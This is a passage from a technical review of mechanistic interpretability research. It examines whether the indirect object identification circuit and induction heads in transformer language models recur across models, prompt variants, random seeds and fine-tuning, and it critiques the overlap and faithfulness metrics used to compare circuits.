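| Pythia 1B | Attention patterns, group ablation | Previous token and S-inhibition heads matter | Name movers matter only in combination; induction heads barely matter | Functional, for some classes |
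| OLMo 1B | Attention patterns, group ablation | S-inhibition heads matter | Weak evidence for name movers; early steps unclear | Functional, for one class |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Attention patterns, group ablation | Name movers matter; S-inhibition heads affect the margin | Early steps unclear | Functional, for two classes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Patching of single heads | Late heads with weak effects | Some don't copy; no test of earlier steps | Functional at most, for the last step |
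| Mamba-370m | Patching, automated search | One layer brings names to the end of the sentence | No attention heads; most roles unknown | Algorithmic consistency in part |

The broad steps of the circuit recur more reliably than the classes of heads. Researchers found heads that attend to the repeated name and affect the choice between the two names in every transformer where they looked for them. Across models, suppression heads may work for or against the correct answer, and induction heads may or may not matter. There is still very little evidence for backup name movers outside GPT-2 small.

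Some of this regularity comes from the task itself, since any model that solves it has to detect which name appears twice. Separately trained models also use one set of heads to redirect another, which is more informative because a model could instead solve the task by suppressing the repeated name directly. Direct tests have found this connection in CPM-distilled, GPT-2 medium and several Pythia models, but nobody has yet reported such a test for OLMo, OLMoE or Gemma.

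Evidence that newer models spread the task over more heads is only modest. Gemma-3-4B fits this pattern best, because no single head has a large effect on the answer. But BLOOM, released in 2022, has eleven name movers, while the newer Qwen2 model of similar size has six. CPM-distilled, which is as small as GPT-2 small, has three. These counts follow model size better than release date, and they probably also depend on how researchers decide which heads to count. A weak effect from one head is also poor evidence that many heads share the task, because other heads may compensate for the intervention, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

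## How much of the partial replication comes from prompts and methods?

The studies of the IOI circuit in other models also changed the prompts or methods. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and compared each sentence with one that contains three unrelated names. The studies of GPT-2 medium and Pythia compared each sentence with one in which the other person does the giving. Xu used a single template and identified heads by their attention patterns. Some of the reported differences between models could therefore come from the prompts or methods. We can estimate the size of these effects by keeping the model fixed and changing only the prompt or only the method.

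### Sentences that repeat both names

GPT-2 small does worse at identifying the indirect object when both names repeat, as its circuit predicts. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The mean logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The extra sentence alone doesn't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.4% when it mentioned "John" instead of "Mary".

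The result supports the circuit but shows that its description is incomplete. The rule "discard the repeated name and output the other" gives no answer here, yet the model still predicted "Mary" in about three-quarters of the sentences.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. One version mentions "Mary" twice by adding "Mary was happy", and the other mentions her three times by adding "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench". The table shows the mean logit differences for 200 sentences of each kind.

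| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model performs worse as "Mary" appears more often in the prompt, but the isolated circuit's performance hardly drops. If the circuit were faithful to the model, its performance should have dropped too.

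Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the test. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate token heads, because no other word needed a route in the standard sentences. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The isolated circuit can therefore detect only the repetition of the wrong answer. The team calls this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the second "John".

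S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the effect. In the full model, it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still completes most of these sentences correctly.

The team then looked for the circuit that the full model uses on these sentences. They repeated the original path patching and found all 26 heads again, with no new name movers. They had to add ten connections carrying information from the second "Mary", and ten more for the third. The extended circuits have a little under 80% of the full model's logit difference.

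How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 causes this, because it attends much more to whichever name comes first. But if this head marks "Mary" more strongly, the later heads should suppress "Mary" more, which would reduce performance. The team leaves the details to future work.

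Small changes in wording affect the model's logit difference even within this variant. It was 1.23 with Wang and colleagues' sentences and 2.12 with Nainani and colleagues', although both sets mention each name twice.

### Seven versions of the task in three models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits across prompts more systematically, using seven versions of the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The versions include sentences with either order of names, in the passive voice, with three names, or with an extra clause about "Mary". Another version uses letters in place of names, so the model completes "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person" with "Y".

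To find a circuit for each version, the team used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the approximate method used for Pythia, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on other versions. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model's logit difference, and 0 if it does no better than a model in which every connection carries its value from an altered sentence. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the circuit found for that version by more than resampling the test sentences could explain.

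They compared seven pairs of versions in each model. Of the 21 IOI pairs, only three transferred in both directions, 14 transferred in one direction, and four failed in both. The change from names to letters failed in both directions in all three models:

| Model | Tested on names: own circuit | Tested on names: letter circuit | Tested on letters: own circuit | Tested on letters: name circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
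| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for two versions. "Different" may be too strong here, because the borrowed circuits still recover between 56% and 79% of the full effect. A common core with some added connections would produce the same pattern. The letter version may have added connections because its last word, "Person", has already occurred three times, each time followed by a letter that ordinary induction heads could copy. In the standard sentence, the only word they could copy after "to" is "the".

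In GPT-2 small, changing the order of the names was enough to make a circuit fail to transfer. The circuit found on sentences that begin with "Mary and John" scored 0.52 on sentences that begin with "John and Mary", whose own circuit scored 0.85. The reverse transfer succeeded (0.55 against 0.59). A study that uses only one order could therefore find a noticeably different circuit from one that mixes both, as the original study did.

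All three models get at least 98% of the standard sentences right, but they differ on other versions. With three names, GPT-2 small drops to 60.8%, while Qwen stays at 98.2% and Llama at 100%. With the extra clause about "Mary", GPT-2 small drops to 68.4% and the other two stay above 99%. The larger models' method for handling these sentences, whatever it is, works much better than GPT-2 small's way of choosing between two repeated names.

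The team also tested sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform. The models had to continue a repeated list of names, and versions of the task differed in how many preceding names the models had to match to find the right continuation. All nine pairs transferred in both directions. This fits the broader finding that induction heads recur across models, but it isn't quite a fair comparison with the IOI circuit, because replacing names with letters is a bigger change than lengthening the match.

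High faithfulness doesn't show that a dataset involves only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of IOI and sequence-completion prompts and searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small. It scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on sequence completion, and the one found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI. At least one of the single-task circuits contained 98% of the mixed circuit's connections between them. Similarly, a circuit found on a mixture of IOI templates may combine several mechanisms, and two teams using different mixtures may find different circuits in the same model.

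### What an overlap score means

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. Two random circuits score slightly above 0 because they share some connections by chance. Suppose each circuit is a random 5% of the model's connections. A given connection is in both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and in at least one with probability 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0975. The expected score is about 0.0025 / 0.0975, or 0.026.

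The highest score we can expect in practice is also well below 1. When Rai and colleagues split the data for one version in half and searched for a circuit in each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58. The model and the type of sentence were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of examples. Overlaps were between 0.30 and 0.48 for the seven pairs of versions that failed to transfer in both directions, three of which came from a task about objects in boxes.

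When two circuits have the same size, the share of each that also appears in the other is 2J / (1 + J), which is easier to interpret:

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two random 5% circuits | 0.026 | 5% |
| Names and letters, GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 46% |
| Names and letters, Llama | 0.38 | 55% |
| Names and letters, Qwen | 0.39 | 56% |
| Two halves of the same data | 0.58 | 73% |

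An overlap of 0.30 is about halfway between the overlap expected by chance and the overlap the search finds when only the examples change. The circuits therefore have more in common than chance would produce, and the change of prompt explains only part of the gap between 0.30 and 1.

Both reference points depend on the setup. If each circuit contains a fraction p of the model's connections, the chance level is p / (2 − p), which rises from 0.026 to 0.11 as p rises from 5% to 20%. The upper reference point of 0.58 isn't a strict limit, since one pair of IOI versions with different syntax had an overlap of 0.86 in Llama. Researchers therefore need to measure the upper reference point for the model, task and number of examples they use.

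Circuit overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether a circuit transfers. Across all of Rai and colleagues' tasks, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

The search method affects overlap at least as much as the prompt does. Nainani and colleagues' extended circuit for sentences that repeat "Mary" has 120 connections, including all 110 of the original ones, an overlap of 110 / 120, or 0.92. Rai and colleagues made nearly the same change to the prompt in their version with the extra clause, and used the same model, but their circuits for the changed and standard sentences overlap by at most 0.57. Nainani and colleagues added to the known circuit, which favours a high overlap, while Rai and colleagues searched from scratch each time.

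Automated searches can find different circuits after changes that seem irrelevant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the circuits edge attribution patching finds on the IOI task vary when only the names change. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, gives substantially different results depending on the order in which it visits the heads of a layer. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found an overlap of 0.071 between the IOI circuits from two variants of attribution patching. Two random circuits would overlap about that much if each contained 13% of the connections.

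Better methods can reduce some of this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a method called CEAP and tests it on four samples of 1,000 examples from the same dataset. The circuits CEAP found overlapped at least as much as those found by the usual method, at similar faithfulness. But the study still searches for circuits in each template separately, because different templates activate different circuits in the same model.

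### Why GPT-2 small scores 99%, 80% or 57%

Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on the IOI task vary so much that they could change whether we think the model solves it at all.

| Study | Sentences | Correct if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 templates, 100 names | Correct name outranks the other name | 99.3% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 4 templates, 29 names, 8 objects | Correct name is the first word the model writes | 79.7% |
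| Xu | 1 template, 42 names, 6 objects | Correct name outranks the other name | 57% |
| Xu | Same sentences | Correct name outranks every other token | 13% |

The scoring rule explains much of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) had the model write a continuation and checked whether it began with the right name. If the model writes "the" or "her", the answer counts as wrong, even if "Mary" is far more likely than "John". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a mean probability of only 49% on the original sentences, so it could often write another word instead.

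One object also accounts for most of the failures. When the sentence was about "the keys", the model failed 42 times out of 45. With the other seven objects, it failed 19 times out of 255, an accuracy of 92.5%. The effect persisted when the researchers generated new sentences with other random seeds. A likely reason is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", which their rule counts as a failure. They found an internal feature related to cryptographic keys that was active on these sentences, but removing it did not restore the model's accuracy.

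The 57% is harder to explain, because Xu compares the same two logits as Wang and colleagues. Xu's prompts don't seem to account for the gap either. The template, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", is almost identical to several of the original ones. Xu uses both orders of names, for which Rai and colleagues measured 98.8% and 99.6%. Zhang's team measured 99.5% in its comparison with a Chinese model.

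A technical error may explain Xu's finding that GPT-2 small doesn't solve the task. Xu chose words that are single tokens in the vocabularies of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but not necessarily in GPT-2's. If GPT-2 splits some names into several tokens, or if the script left out the space before a name, the script would compare the wrong logits and accuracy would drift towards 50%. This explanation is a guess, but the finding is probably wrong, because three other teams report accuracy of about 99%. The error wouldn't affect the ablations in Xu's three larger models, which used suitable words.

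### How the ablation changes the faithfulness score

A faithfulness score depends on what researchers remove when they isolate a circuit, as the isolated circuit's success with repeated names showed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or individual neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
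- which replacement value to use, such as zero, noise, an average or the value from another sentence
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Each of the seven earlier studies the paper compares made a different combination of choices. Faithfulness scores for the IOI circuit and two others changed considerably with apparently minor variations.

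The method used to test a circuit changes what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with the same grammar removes the names but keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes both, so the circuit has to do more. If researchers run an altered sentence and restore the circuit's normal values, some of the restored signal can travel through connections outside the circuit, whereas if they run a normal sentence and corrupt everything outside the circuit, the signal can travel only through the circuit.

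When the method stays the same, the score is fairly stable. Nainani and colleagues tested the original circuit on newly generated sentences, using nearly the same method as Wang and colleagues, and got 90% where Wang and colleagues had got 87%. Changing the search method can change the score much more. On the standard sentences in GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' 5% circuit scored 0.73 when they searched with integrated gradients, 0.07 with the simpler form of attribution patching, and 0.94 when they ablated each connection directly. The last search used 200 sentences instead of 600, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.07 and 0.94.

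Direct ablation, which doesn't rely on the gradient approximation, also confirmed that the circuits for names and letters don't transfer fully in GPT-2 small. The name circuit scored 0.62 on letters, where the letter circuit scored 0.90, and the letter circuit scored 0.65 on names, where the name circuit scored 0.94.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

We can't use Jaccard similarity, which measures overlap between sets of connections, to determine whether two models differ more than two prompts do, because connections in GPT-2 small can't be matched by number to connections in Pythia. Between models, we can compare only the roles of the heads and how much each role contributes.

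Changing the prompt makes little difference to which heads GPT-2 small uses or what they do. Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 heads on their new sentences, and most did the same job. Suppression heads help GPT-2 medium and most Pythia models choose the correct name, but in GPT-2 small they lower that name's score, and this therefore looks like a real difference between the models. Repeating the search in GPT-2 small from scratch would make this more certain, since Nainani and colleagues started from the known circuit.

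Claims about exact connections or the number of heads in a circuit are less secure because they depend heavily on the examples and the search method. The ranking of head groups in Xu's three larger models is an intermediate case. Xu used the same sentences and tests in all three, so a difference in method can't explain why different groups mattered most. But Xu used only one template, so the ranking might not hold for others.

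The choice of altered sentence may also affect which heads researchers find. If the altered sentence makes the other person the giver, it still repeats a name. Patching from it can reveal a head that carries the identity or position of the repeated name, but not one that only signals that some name has occurred twice. A sentence with three unrelated names, which Wang and colleagues used, would reveal both. Patching from a sentence that still repeats a name could have hidden some duplicate token heads in Pythia-160M, though the same method did find them in the larger Pythia models.

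A fair comparison would therefore test both models on the same sentences, with names that are single tokens in both vocabularies, and report each version of the task separately. It would use the same altered sentences, search method, ablation method and criteria for assigning roles. It would also report how often each model ranks the correct name above the other name, and how often it ranks the correct name above every other token. Researchers would then repeat the search within each model, once on new examples of the same kind and once on another version of the task. A difference between the models would count as evidence that they differ only if it were larger than the differences found within each model.

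Circuit size is difficult to hold fixed across models. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by Rai and colleagues' count, so a 5% circuit contains about 1,600. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million, so a 5% circuit contains about 50,000. Using the same percentage gives the larger model far more connections for the same simple task, but using the same number might leave out heads that share a role. Comparing the smallest circuits that reach the same faithfulness avoids choosing a size in advance, but both faithfulness scores must come from the same ablation.

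## Do retrained and fine-tuned copies of a model have the same heads?

Retraining a model from a new random seed is the easiest test of whether a mechanism recurs. The architecture and training data stay the same, so a mechanism that depends on them should reappear. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it in another family of models. Reappearing is weaker evidence about other families, because the mechanism may still need that architecture or data.

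Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Unlike a retrained copy, a fine-tuned model starts with all the heads of the original, so the question is whether those heads keep their roles.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

Developers usually release a single training run of each model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten runs at every size. Each run has its own seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training text. The training software shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences, so two runs share all their documents but never see the same sequences. A difference between two runs can therefore come from the starting weights, the data order or both.

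Training turned out to be mostly stable. Seeds of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at about the same points in training. They did not give all the same answers, however. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 of 143,000, the chance-corrected agreement between models trained with different seeds (κ) was roughly 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. κ was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, but the team suspects the models were then choosing the same wrong default answers.

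Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of their weights had departed from the usual pattern long before that. Anyone who studied only one of these runs could easily mistake its peculiarities for properties of the model. Van der Wal and colleagues did not examine individual circuits, and they left when circuits form in each seed to future work.

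### Previous token heads in nine seeds

Trott used these models to study previous token heads. The experiment covered nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and used sentences from ten English stories. Each head received a score for each sentence:

R = (1 ÷ (n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the head's attention weight from token i to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no token before it. In a sentence of four tokens with attention weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head would score 0.8.

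In all four sizes, the strongest head's score began to rise steeply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single curve to all the runs, with the training step as its only input, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score (R² = 0.95). Over training, the average correlation between the scores of two seeds was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes.

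These figures overstate how precisely the runs agree. Twelve of the 16 snapshots come from the first 1,000 steps, when most scores were still low, so any group of runs with one large rise in the same interval would produce a high R². Still, the rise does occur in the same interval across these runs, roughly between steps 512 and 2,000.

Larger models showed a slightly earlier and steeper rise, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. The higher scores may partly be because larger models have more heads. The model with 410 million parameters has 16 times as many heads as the one with 14 million, so its highest score would tend to be higher even if individual heads were no more specialised.

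The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers. The position results also changed when Trott compared attention to the preceding token with attention to the current one, though the timing results held. Trott did not ablate any of the heads, so the experiment shows that this attention pattern recurs across seeds, but not that the heads have the same function.

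For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues' check with three seeds also found little variation in timing.

### Heads for ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott, in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of a word. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", these heads attend from "lamb" to the word before it, which shows whether the lamb is food or an animal. They followed nine copies of Pythia-14M, trained from different random seeds, through all 154 snapshots. In every copy, attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the copies and in layer 4 in the rest.

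Trott found the same split between layers for previous token heads. The two results probably aren't independent, because the informative word always came directly before the noun in these sentences, so an ordinary previous token head would also score highly. Rivière and Trott tested this in the standard release of Pythia-14M by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The strongest head then attended mainly to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". They did not repeat this test in the other seeds.

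The causal evidence also comes from the standard release. When Rivière and Trott disabled the attention patterns of these two heads, the model's representations of the nouns matched human judgments of meaning less well, and the match worsened more than when they disabled two other heads in the layer. We don't know whether the corresponding heads in layer 4 have the same function in other seeds.

Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, say that the nine seeds differed in both their starting weights and the sequence of tokens they saw. Rivière and Trott say that the sequence was the same for all nine, which would leave the starting weights as the only cause of the difference in layer.

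### Comparing every head across 1,210 runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, an ICML paper, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads in a model, not just one kind. They trained 24 configurations of small GPT-style models 50 times each. The models had two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and either MLPs or none, and were trained with one of two optimisers (the procedures that update the weights). The team also trained two versions of GPT-2 small's architecture five times each.

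To measure the stability of a head, they looked for its closest match in each of the other runs:

1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts and record their attention weights.
2. Compare the head's weights with those of every head in the same layer of the other model, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 if they never attend to the same positions. Average it over the prompts.
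3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

In symbols, the stability of head h is

S(h) = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ (average over prompts of cos(Aₕ, Aⱼ))

where N is the number of runs, n stands for each of the other runs, and j for each head in the corresponding layer.

In the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Across the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80% of the way through. The difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads forming one layer earlier or later, as in Trott's experiment, can't alone explain the low scores.

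This could be a problem for the IOI circuit, because its induction and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small lie between 50 and 75% of the way through the model, where Bali and colleagues found the poorest matches.

Stability also depended on the optimiser. The team compared Adam with AdamW, a version whose weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. AdamW clearly improved stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, but had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which fits the team's suggestion that uncontrolled weight growth makes heads less reproducible.

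Bali and colleagues conclude that circuits are less universal than the similar performance of retrained models suggests. They warn that circuits reported without checks across several runs could be "stochastic artifacts" of one run. They consider the residual stream a more promising place to look for universal mechanisms because it was more similar across runs than the heads were. However, they measured the two kinds of similarity with different methods, so the comparison is loose.

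The warning is reasonable, but the stability scores are hard to interpret for any particular circuit. Several heads in one model can share the same best match in another. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, which makes a good match easy to find, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. Some of the drop in stability could occur because middle-layer heads are harder to match.

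The prompts included openings of stories, recipes and emails, but the team did not design them to activate the IOI circuit. Two name movers from different runs could both attend to "Mary" in an IOI sentence and still differ on a recipe. Two heads with matching attention patterns could also write different information.

The team tested how much each head matters by setting its output to zero and measuring the increase in prediction error. They report that unstable heads become relatively more important in later layers. The correlations behind this claim are small and noisy, so it is much less well supported than the drop in stability.

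### When different seeds predict the same words

Models can have different heads and still make the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the predictions of different seeds are. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities p and q that two models assign to each possible next token s:

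KL = Σₛ p(s) · log(p(s) ÷ q(s))

The result is 0 when the predictions are identical. If one seed gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "the" 20%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.33 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
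|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | All tokens about equally likely | Small and steady |
| 16–256 | Tokens according to how common they are | Falls sharply |
| 256–2,000 | Tokens that depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Increasingly accurate use of context | Falls slowly in larger models |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models became better at predicting text and less like one another, so they must have been learning to use context in different ways. The smallest models never converged again and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds converged in their predictions for common words and function words, but their predictions for rare words ended further apart than at the start.

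The last phase began at about the same time as in-context learning improved. Fehlauer and colleagues link this improvement to the formation of induction heads, which they suggest may also stabilise training. The link is plausible because induction heads in any seed should promote the same next token when a passage repeats. But they measured in-context learning, not the heads, and did not remove any heads to test the link. The learning rate also stopped rising at around step 2,000, which could have contributed to the change, and they acknowledge that this schedule may affect the results.

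### Training GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 passes through the data. At each stage, they searched for the circuit again with the original path-patching method. The table gives the mean logit difference for the whole model and for the circuit they found. The last column shows how much of the circuit's logit difference came from heads outside the original circuit.

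| Passes through the data | Full model | New circuit alone | Contribution of added heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The logit difference was about 3.6 before fine-tuning. The original heads accounted for about 80% of the new circuit's performance after three passes, and they accounted for more than 98% after 100 passes. Most of the improvement therefore came from heads already in the circuit. Chhabra and colleagues call this "amplification" and report that it also occurs when they fine-tune the model on more general datasets.

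Name mover 9.9, for example, attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly. Inserting the fine-tuned model's attention patterns into the original model improved its performance on the task too. The added heads did the same kinds of work as existing ones. Some heads also changed class. Head 10.10, originally a backup name mover, began to act as an ordinary one, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes.

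Fine-tuning also strengthened the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. Chhabra and colleagues found this counterintuitive, but copy suppression offers a partial explanation, because the more the name movers promote a name, the more the negative name movers should suppress it.

### Training it on wrong answers

Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, the last word was a random name that did not appear earlier in the sentence. After three passes through the data, the model still gave the correct name a slightly higher logit than unrelated names. For a sentence about John and Mary, "Mary" had a logit of 21.70 and "Elizabeth" 21.40. The name movers could no longer copy the correct name. The team traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered the name movers away from both names instead of only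 the repeated one.

A second dataset ended each sentence with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes over it, the logit difference had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and removing the S-inhibition heads had almost no effect. The negative name movers began to suppress the repeated name. This surprised Chhabra and colleagues, but copy suppression predicts it, since the name movers were now promoting that name. The negative name movers may have changed their output mainly because their input changed.

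In both cases, most of the damage was in the heads of the original circuit, and the team found no new mechanism that suppressed the correct answer. A third dataset of altered sentences had no noticeable effect on the circuit. When the team retrained the two corrupted models on correct IOI sentences, the models' performance recovered and a circuit similar to the original returned, with stronger effects than before. The team found the same strengthening, localised damage and recovery on another task, in which the model completes a date range with a later year.

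These results are good evidence that the IOI circuit survives moderate changes to the model's weights, at least in GPT-2 small. But they don't show that the circuit would form again in a model trained from a new seed. A few passes of fine-tuning may leave most of the original weights nearly unchanged, so the heads could have recovered their roles because parts of the original circuit remained, and a model trained from scratch would start without those parts.

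The corrupted models also show that a head can have a different function after fine-tuning. In the model trained to repeat "Mark", head 9.9 still copies a name, but the wrong one. Anyone using the original circuit to explain a fine-tuned model would therefore need to test the heads again.

### The IOI circuit across seeds

None of these studies traces the full IOI circuit in several seeds of the same model. The closest evidence comes from Dahiya and Blondin, who found that ten runs of Pythia-160M all temporarily preferred the wrong name, and that the suppressing heads were helpful in their two Stanford GPT-2 models. Neither result shows whether the same seven classes of heads form each time or connect in the same way.

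This leaves some of the differences between model families unexplained. The opposite effects of the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia could come from the architecture, the training data, or an accident of the one run that OpenAI released. The same is true of the missing duplicate token heads in Pythia-160M. Heads can change roles even within one training run of that model, so we shouldn't assume that ten runs would all end with the same set of heads.

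The models for such a study already exist. PolyPythias includes ten seeds of Pythia-160M, which has a published circuit for comparison. Bali and colleagues have also released their retrained versions of GPT-2 small, but these were trained on only 9 billion tokens. Name movers emerged in Pythia after 2 to 8 billion tokens, so the circuit might have barely formed in these models. With ten seeds, researchers could begin to estimate how much the circuit varies. For example, if a class of heads appeared in all ten, we could say with 95% confidence that it forms in at least 74% of training runs of that model (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

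## What separates mechanisms that transfer from those that do not?

Induction heads form in nearly every transformer with at least two layers, while some parts of the IOI circuit are missing or work differently in other models. This difference has at least five possible explanations. Induction may be more useful for predicting text, have fewer parts, or have fewer alternatives that do the same job. The difference could also come from how researchers describe the two mechanisms or from how similar the compared models are. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so each needs a falsifiable prediction.

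### Usefulness for predicting text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so training should favour the mechanisms that improve those predictions most often. Almost all text repeats itself, and an induction head helps whenever a repeated passage continues as it did before. Sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other are much rarer, so a model predicts almost as well if its version of the IOI circuit is incomplete.

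Trott proposes two criteria for mechanisms that are likely to recur. The mechanism's function should be closely tied to sequences of tokens, the units a model works with, rather than to an abstract concept that people chose in advance. This gives it a clear link to the training objective. The mechanism should also be able to generalize from exact tokens to kinds of token. Induction heads meet both criteria, since some seem to match meanings as well as exact repetitions. But Trott derived the criteria from the success of induction heads, so induction heads can't also serve as evidence for them.

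*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a more direct test, which changes the training data of Pythia models and measures the effect on their induction heads. The team first estimated how much each training text z promotes a given head:

influence(z) = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹ · ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the text, and ∇f is the gradient of the head's score on an induction test, both with respect to the head's own weights only. The matrix H describes the curvature of the error with respect to those weights. The influence is positive if counting the text slightly more in training would raise the head's score.

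The team then retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters through the period in which induction heads form. Ignoring the most influential texts, which made up at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating those texts made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had almost no effect. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, and included XML files, LaTeX documents, database records and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg".

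These texts affected how quickly the heads developed more than how well they eventually scored, since the final scores were similar in all the runs. The influential texts were also spread evenly through training, and induction heads kept developing during a stretch in which the team ignored a random 95% of the texts. This is good evidence for the usefulness explanation. If copying helps predict nearly any sample of ordinary text, nearly any training run should produce heads that copy.

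The kinds of text that promote the heads are also similar across model sizes. The team used a language model to extract the repetitive patterns from texts that were influential in Pythia-14M and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10 to 16% in all four models. In Pythia-160M, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, whereas patterns extracted with Pythia-160M itself raised it only to 0.521.

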